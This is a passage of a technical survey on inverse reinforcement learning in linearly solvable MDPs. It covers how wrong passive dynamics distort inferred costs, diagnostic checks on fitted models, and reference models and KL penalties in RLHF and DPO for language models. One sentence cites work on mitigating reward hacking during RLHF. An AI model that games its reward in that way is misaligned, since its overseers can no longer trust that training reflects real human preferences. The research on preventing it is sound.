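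The study did not infer costs, but the same estimate of p would mislead an observer who did. If the fitted p is narrow in a region where baseline data are sparse, an ordinary movement by the demonstrator will appear to have a very large control cost. The observer can then explain the movement only by inferring large cost differences between nearby states. If p instead widened where data are missing, those costs would remain uncertain, which more accurately reflects what the observer knows.

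### Options that appear more than once

A uniform default gives more probability to whatever the observer lists more often. That is why, in the earlier example of a driver at a junction, listing the two lanes of the left-hand road separately made each lane seem more costly than the road on the right.

Transport researchers face this problem in the recursive logit model of route choice. In this model a traveller chooses one link of the road network at a time, weighing the cost of that link and the expected cost of the onward journey, with some random variation. If c(y|x) is the cost of moving from x to y, its equation in terms of desirability is

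```
z(x) = sum over y of exp(−c(y|x)) z(y)
```

The LMDP has the same equation when c(y|x) = q(x) − log p(y|x). Without a separate p, each complete route has a probability proportional to exp(−total cost), so two routes that differ only in their last hundred metres still count as two options. A junction becomes attractive simply because it has many onward links.

An observer who uses an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics can avoid the error at the driver's junction by treating the left-hand road as one state that divides into lanes only after the turn. The passive dynamics then give each road a probability of one half, and each of the two left-hand lanes a probability of one quarter.

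One correction to the recursive logit gives each link an extra attribute based on how much travellers would use it under a preliminary version of the model. The weight of this attribute is estimated from data. The nested recursive logit lets the amount of random variation differ between links, so that overlapping routes are no longer independent options. In an LMDP, the observer can instead divide one option's passive probability among its near-duplicates.

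For continuous movement there is no list of routes to count, but the same problem arises wherever many similar trajectories crowd together. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a model called LESS, which reduces the weight of a trajectory that resembles many others:

```
P(ς)  ∝  exp( −cost of ς ) / ( total similarity of ς to all trajectories )
```

The similarity between two trajectories falls off as a bell curve with the distance between their features, such as length or distance from an obstacle. The LESS formula has the same structure as relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with one over the total similarity in place of the baseline probability. LESS therefore uses a default distribution over whole trajectories that spreads probability evenly over features instead of over trajectories.

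Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between routes drawn on a grid. When one good route went left and one went right, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right. If every route counted equally, the share choosing the left should have dropped to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, significantly different from 23% but not from 47.5%. An observer who assumed a uniform default over the four routes would infer from the second group's choices that the left route was 0.73 nats better than each of the others. If the default instead gave each side a probability of one half, the same choices would imply that the left route was 0.36 nats worse. The first group's choices implied that it was 0.10 nats worse.

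This result supports grouping similar options, but the second group had only 37 people, who each made one simple choice. They also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and another 1,200 from the standard model, then used both models to infer preferences. Each model was more accurate than the other on the data it had generated. The standard model learned too little from a demonstration in a crowded region of feature space and too much from one in a sparse region.

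Twelve people then guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In separate tasks, they had to keep the mug close to a table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. Such an arm has too many possible trajectories to list, so the inference relied on random samples of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten samples of each size and measured how much the conclusions varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but the difference was not significant with 300 or more. The table task showed a similar advantage, while the body task showed a difference only at 1,000.

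When the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people, LESS gave less consistent results than the standard model. They suggest that a few demonstrations from sparse regions kept the standard model's conclusions stable by dominating them. Stable conclusions can still be wrong, and nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

### How far small errors can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of a demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred costs. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a true demonstrator whose policy differs from the assumed one by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest possible squared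 distance between two sets of parameters. The proof raises the demonstrator's probability in narrow spikes at exactly the recorded actions. These spikes hardly affect the KL divergence, but they change which reward makes the recorded actions most likely.

Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice. It also has little bearing on wrong passive dynamics, because it lets the demonstrator have a different bias for each possible reward, while the passive dynamics in an LMDP stay the same when the costs change.

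Their second theorem gives a limit on the error. Let θ be the reward parameters. If the log probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction, then

```
expected squared error in θ  ≤  (2/c) · average KL(true policy || assumed policy)
```

The average is over the states that the demonstrator visits, and both policies use the true θ. An LMDP with a separate cost-to-go for each state does not meet the condition, even though L(v) is convex. The probability of a move from one state does not depend on the cost-to-go of states that the move cannot reach, so it has no curvature in those directions.

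The condition does hold in the example of the hand, where k is the only unknown and the observer knows that it lies between 0 and 2. There c is 1/32. For the person who hovers around the target, the average KL divergence is 0.075 nats, so the theorem limits the squared error in k to 4.8. The actual squared error is 0.013. The theorem's limit adds no useful information here, because the true k is 1 and the known range of k already limits the squared error to 1.

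A more accurate model of the human can make the inferred reward worse. In the example of two rooms with opposite habits, correcting the default in room A halves the average KL divergence, from 0.19 to 0.10 nats, but raises the error in the inferred cost from 0 to 0.69 nats. Hong and colleagues conclude from the linear upper bound on the error that a more accurate model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but this does not follow, because the error can rise while the bound falls. The example meets the condition of strong concavity if the cost difference has a known maximum.

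Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated agents chose between a distant goal and a smaller reward nearby, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated that chance, and others gave too little weight to future rewards. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the divergence between the true and assumed policies, and small divergences gave small errors. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad.

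The researchers also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy. The error shrank as the mixture became more like the human play. But every step in this series moved straight towards the correct model. Improving a default one piece at a time does not guarantee this, as the two rooms show. Each experiment also had only one unknown parameter, whereas a typical LMDP has one per state.

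Other simulations suggest that a wrong model can harm inference more than the demonstrator's irrationality does. In *Human irrationality*, inference with the standard noisily rational model was much worse than inference with the correct model of the irrationality, and this gap was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a better one. An observer who assumes the person looks far ahead will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

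Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an error in the environment instead of the person. An expert acts in one environment, and a learner uses maximum causal entropy inference to match how often the expert visits each state, but in an environment with different transition probabilities. With discount factor γ, the learner's loss compared with learning from an expert in its own environment is at most

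```
γ / (1 − γ)² · (largest absolute reward) · d
```

where d is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action.

The example in which the loss is proportional to d shows the same mechanism as the matching of arrivals. An expert always takes the action that leads to a good state, but slips into a bad one 10% of the time. Nobody slips in the learner's environment, so the learner has to choose the bad state deliberately 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1 and −1, it loses 1.8 of a possible total reward of 9. An observer who assumes too little passive noise in an LMDP makes a related mistake by treating the demonstrator's accidents as choices.

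The limit becomes very loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest reward of 1 and d = 0.02, it is 198, while the largest possible difference between two policies is 200. Viano and colleagues propose training the learner against an opponent that takes over a fixed fraction of its moves. In grid worlds, this kept performance closer to the ideal when the expert's environment was noisier than the learner's, but it could reduce performance slightly when the expert's environment had little noise. On a continuous grid, relative entropy inference also worked better with the opponent than without it. Relative entropy inference is closer to KL control because it has a baseline distribution, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also limits only the loss in performance, not the error in the inferred costs.

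Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters, the method Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant can change the parameters a lot without changing the ranking of policies. Two rewards can also be very close and yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank policies the same way.

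How serious a wrong noise level seems depends on the measure of error. When the starting positions are widely spread, halving the assumed σ² doubles the inferred state cost everywhere. Under Skalse and Abate's measure this is not an error, because the inferred costs still rank all policies correctly by state cost. But the doubling matters if the observer wants to compare two people, or to predict how someone will trade displacement against control or a known payment.

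Skalse and Abate use their measure to conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers. They analyse the three most common models (perfect optimality, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy), and their framework also allows others. But both this paper and the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* define robustness only when some reward under the assumed model reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. An LMDP with a wrong default usually has no such reward, unless the wrong default is a tilted version of the right one. The earlier paper proves that a model is robust to a different demonstrator only when the difference amounts to a harmless change of reward, meaning one that does not matter for the observer's purpose. Inference with a tilted default is therefore robust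 only if the resulting change in the costs is harmless in this sense.

None of these theorems gives a useful limit on the effect of wrong passive dynamics in an LMDP. Any such limit must depend on how the states connect. Consider a long corridor where an indifferent walker steps forward or back with equal probability, except in cell 1, where staying replaces stepping back. An observer assumes that the passive probability of stepping forward is 0.51 in odd cells and 0.49 in even cells. The choice between stepping back and forward lets the observer compare only cells of the same parity, so the small errors add up along the corridor, in opposite directions for odd and even cells. The inferred cost is −0.74 nats in cell 19 and +0.78 in cell 20, although the walker has no preferences and no assumed probability is wrong by more than one percentage point. If every cell had a substantial passive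 chance of staying put, the observer could compare neighbouring cells directly and the errors would not build up in this way.

### Checks on a fitted model

Before fitting costs, an analyst should compute the passive probability of every recorded transition and look at the lowest values. This takes one pass through the data and reveals transitions that the passive dynamics exclude, which L(v) can hide. A cluster of very improbable transitions in one region suggests that the passive dynamics are too narrow there. If the passive dynamics came from baseline data, the analyst can check whether those data cover the region.

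Comparing the recorded and predicted counts for each transition after the fit tests the default. Total arrivals match by construction, so their agreement doesn't support the default. In the example where the habit takes the person to the garden 80% of the time from A and 50% from B, the model predicts 65 garden exits from each room, but the record has 80 from A and 50 from B. Twice the difference in log likelihood between the recorded frequencies and the fitted model is 20.3. With one degree of freedom, a correct model would produce a value this large less than once in 100,000 samples, so even 200 transitions are enough to reject the default.

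The number of spare comparisons is the number of independent transition probabilities minus the number of independent ratios of desirabilities. The corridor of four cells has three of each, which leaves no spare comparisons to test. A grid of 100 squares with eight possible moves from each, wrapping around at its edges, has 700 probabilities and 99 ratios, which leaves 601. When the test rejects the model, the default may be wrong, but it may also be that the demonstrator cannot choose outcomes freely or that the states omit something that affects the choice.

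Fitting the model separately to different starting states can help locate the problem. Under the correct model, rooms A and B should imply the same difference between the garden and the street, apart from sampling error. In the example, they imply differences of 1.39 nats and zero. For continuous movement, the analyst can compare the spread of the steps around their predicted means with the predicted variance, both near the target and far from it.

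A default can pass all of these tests and still be a tilted version of the true one. Only tasks with known costs or suitable changes to the environment can reveal this. The analyst can at least measure how much the conclusions depend on the default by repeating the inference with half and double the noise variance, with several values of ε, and with similar states merged or split. If the garden has a lower inferred cost than the street under every plausible default, the order of the two costs is more credible than the size of the difference.

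Simulation can show how large the errors might be in a particular task. The analyst chooses a set of costs, generates behaviour under one plausible default and infers the costs assuming another. Repeating this with the recorded starting states and the actual number of transitions shows which costs the experiment could recover if the default were wrong. In the long corridor, a simulation would reveal the false costs in cells 19 and 20 before anyone recorded any behaviour.

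## Reference models in the place of passive dynamics for language models

Engineers who fine-tune a language model can use a saved copy of it, called the reference model, as the passive dynamics, so they do not have to guess the default. The copy gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so anyone who has it can compute p for any text. With this choice of p, a standard training objective for language models is an LMDP. It is less clear what we can infer from the resulting rewards about the people who wrote or judged the training text.

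### Text generation as an LMDP

The state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt. Each token determines the next state, so a distribution over tokens is also a distribution over next states. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes generation this way, as a decision problem with deterministic transitions. The free-choice assumption, which fails for a driver on ice, holds exactly here until someone else, such as the user, adds to the text. An opening that the reference model seldom finishes well can still be a good choice, because the generator also chooses the ending.

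In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a separate model learns a reward r from their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

```
E[r]  −  β KL(π || p)
```

Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign gives the LMDP. A complete answer has a state cost of −r/β, a partial answer has none, and the KL divergence is the control cost. The coefficient β is the weight that Piray and Daw call λ. Because KL costs add up along a path, the penalty on an answer is the sum of the penalties on its tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply the reward at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over the tokens. The reference model has often already been fine-tuned on example answers.

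The desirability of a partial answer is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish it. There are far too many endings to compute this average, so training only approximates the optimal policy. Excluded transitions are rarely a problem, because token probabilities are usually non-zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes this, but adds that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.01, forcing that answer has a control cost of 460 nats. With β = 0.1, this would be worthwhile only if the answer's reward were about 46 points higher than that of the reference model's usual answers.

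### The log ratio as a reward

For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the optimal policy is

```
π(y|x) = p(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x), the desirability of the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this for the reward:

```
r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

Z(x) cannot be computed because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The paper's method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore needs no separate reward model. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with odds of exp(r(A) − r(B)). It replaces the rewards with log ratios and adjusts the language model until these ratios predict the recorded preferences.

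Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions and with any reference model, a log ratio can represent any reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Preference data alone therefore cannot show that a reference model is the wrong default.

The 2024 paper extends the result to single tokens. In terms of costs, if s is the text so far, a is the next token and s' is the resulting text, then

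```
log( π(a|s) / p(a|s) ) = v(s) − q(s,a) − v(s')
```

Uchibe built his classifier on the same relation, except that here the cost can depend on the token. The intermediate costs-to-go cancel when we sum these log ratios over an answer. We therefore know the total cost of a complete answer up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that cost is divided among the tokens.

The division is ambiguous because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The policy's probabilities therefore never directly compare texts with different beginnings, and the first section's condition for unique state costs fails. There are also no spare comparisons for testing the default. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless find that token log ratios can help identify which parts of an answer earn reward.

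Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the objective without any notion of effort. The reference model is a prior distribution, exp(r/β) is evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. Without the KL term, the optimal model would produce only the highest-reward answers, even if the reward described human preferences perfectly. The penalty therefore helps define the desired distribution. One could describe a human writer in the same way, with habits as the prior and purposes as the evidence, without claiming that departing from habit takes effort.

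Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. It also gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as β. Researchers still use the equivalence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it again for language-model agents. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) writes the objective with policies over next states, as in an LMDP.

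### The same preferences with different reference models

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for A is higher by log 3, or 1.10. The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A with three reference models. The last column shows the reward advantage for A that an observer would infer from people's writing, with β = 1, if they wrote answer A 75% of the time.

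| Reference probability of A | Tuned probability of A, β = 1 | Tuned probability of A, β = 0.5 | Reward advantage of A inferred from writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 |

Comparisons therefore determine the difference in reward, and the reference model affects only the tuned policy. With demonstrations, the behaviour is given and the inferred reward depends on the reference model. In the last row, the reference model already produces text like the demonstrators', so the demonstrators seem to have no preference.

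The case in the last row can also arise in DPO. When the model that produced the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the preferred answers. In this example, that reference model would give A a probability of 0.75. Tuning then applies the preference a second time and raises that to 0.90.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a reference model's bias can pass into the tuned model even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, the minority preference disappears entirely from the tuned model's answers. The paper adds that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. In the table, the tuned model matches the 75% preference only when the reference is evenly split between the two answers and β is 1. With β = 0.1, it would give answer A more than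 99.9% of the time with any of the three references.

### What the reference model can represent in people

A language model learns from text that many people wrote for many purposes, so as a reference model it resembles average behaviour more than it resembles how a body moves when no control is applied. If the text reflected one set of costs, a reward inferred from demonstrations would, as with other baseline data, leave out any aims that the demonstrators shared with the people who wrote the text, such as being understood.

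Reference models do not always reproduce the variety of human text, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned on examples can produce text that is less or more diverse than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset. As with movement, a default that is too narrow would overstate the control cost of ordinary human variation.

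The people who compare answers have defaults of their own. The Bradley–Terry model is an LMDP with one step and an even default between the two answers, so it treats any habit of judgement as part of the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, study one such habit, a bias towards typical text. They model the learned reward as

```
r = true usefulness + α log p + noise
```

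where p is the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) gives the answer. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs with equal ratings for correctness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. People therefore rated the more probable answer as more helpful on average.

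If p is also the reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to

```
p(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( true usefulness / β )
```

The reference probability now counts more than once. Suppose two answers are equally useful and have reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If α equals β, the tuned model chooses the more typical answer 94% of the time. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues used log probabilities per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The estimates are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

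This result is relevant to human demonstrators because it shows that a model trained on human text can predict part of a person's judgement that correctness does not explain. The bias toward typical wording may not be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people like text they can process easily, but typical wording may also be clearer, and a rater might reasonably value clarity.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares what people prefer with what they write. The researchers trained models only on human-written answers and gave preferred answers more weight. In all four combinations of model and dataset, this improved predictions of preferences but worsened predictions of held-out human answers. Tuning a model to please people therefore does not necessarily make it a better model of human writers. The loss of accuracy does not in itself prove that people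 write differently from how they judge, because uneven weighting alone can cause some loss. Forty random reassignments of the weights also made human answers harder to predict.

Data from people who both write and compare answers could help separate the default from the reward. An analyst would estimate the reward from the comparisons, then divide the writing probabilities by exp(r/β) to get the default. For example, if people preferred A to B in 75% of comparisons but wrote A only 25% of the time, their default probability of writing A would be 10% with β = 1. This method assumes that people have the same aims in both tasks, and it requires a value for β.

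### Changing or removing the reference model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how the reference model affects training. They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other a Tulu 2 model based on Llama 2, on 64,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The table gives the best length-adjusted score for each reference.

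| Reference model | Mistral model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The starting model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |
| None | 12.84 | Not reported |

A stronger reference helped only in some combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar enough to the model being trained, since the best pairs came from related model families. The tuned model may also have improved by partly copying the reference. The Mistral model scored 20.25, close to the 20.55 its stronger reference scored on its own.

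The results were also sensitive to β. With the starting model as the reference, the Mistral model scored best at β = 0.01, while the Tulu model scored best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's log ratios matched GPT-4's ranking on 72% of held-out pairs, but its answer probabilities matched on only 50%. The probability a model gives an answer can therefore be a poor guide to the reward it has learned.

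Training without a reference model still involves a default. Liu and colleagues prove that their version without a reference is equivalent to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which makes the default uniform over complete answers. Most of its probability is on long answers because there are vastly more of them. This may help explain why the model trained without a reference wrote answers about twice as long as those of the best model with one. The model without a reference did best at β = 100, where the true optimum would be nearly random strings of tokens. Its answers were presumably readable because training began from a competent model and did not reach that optimum, so the starting model still acted as a kind of default.

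These experiments are about how to train a model. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the answers, and a higher score does not mean that a reference describes human habits better. The same applies to *Pre-DPO* (2025), which tunes a model once and then uses the result as the reference for another round. That reference is meant to guide training towards better answers, whereas a model of a demonstrator needs a reference that predicts what the person would do by default.

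### The KL penalty in recent training

By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues for constraints that adapt as the model changes, and reports substantially higher rewards in dialogue and programming while training stayed stable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalizing the training gradients worked better in its experiments than keeping or removing the KL penalty, both with human feedback and in mathematics.

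Evidence in favour of the KL penalty often concerns stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty from the widely used algorithm GRPO made errors increase during training when the only reward came at the end. But that experiment had no separate reference model, and the penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot of the model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that a KL penalty can stabilise learning from outdated samples. An automatic checker supplied the reward in that study, so the result is not evidence about the defaults of human writers or raters.

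Some training methods with a KL penalty do not solve the LMDP either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's original penalty ignores how each token affects the KL cost of later ones. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that even an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can push training in the wrong direction, depending on how the algorithm uses it. This matters when inferring a reward from a tuned model, because the log ratio equals the reward, up to the prompt term, only if training has reached the optimum.

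### Inferring rewards from written demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can also start from example answers instead of comparisons. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) does this with T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and with PaLM 2 models. Its method has no reference model. It combines ordinary next-token imitation with a penalty on the size of the reward implied at each step. A total reward can be divided among tokens in many ways, and the penalty determines which division is used. Like maximum causal entropy, the method has a uniform default over tokens, so it treats every regularity of the language, including grammar, as a preference.

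The researchers had no true rewards for comparison, so they checked whether the inferred rewards agreed with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1 for summaries, 0.43 with BLEU for English-to-German translations and 0.17 with correct answers to school mathematics problems. For rewards taken from a model trained only to imitate, the correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.04. Imitation leaves one number undetermined in each state, so there was little reason to expect a meaningful reward from it.

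ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written one. The higher correlations therefore show that the inferred reward favours text resembling the demonstrations, which is what the method trains it to do. The correctness of mathematics answers is a more independent test, and the inferred reward agreed only weakly with it. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because the correctness score depends only on the final number, while the inferred reward covers the whole answer. The method also improved accuracy on the mathematics problems and gave more varied answers than imitation alone, but these improvements in the trained model don't show that the inferred reward captures what the writers wanted.

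Later work applies the approach to reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to produce expert-like answers while a critic learns to distinguish them from real expert answers, which removes the need for an automatic checker. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from experts' reasoning steps, then uses it to train a model, rank its answers and locate errors. A critic that compares experts with the current model has a baseline that changes as the model trains. Its judgements may be useful throughout training without measuring the experts' preferences against any fixed human default. A more direct test of those preferences would be to ask the same experts to compare new answers and see whether the inferred reward predicts their choices.
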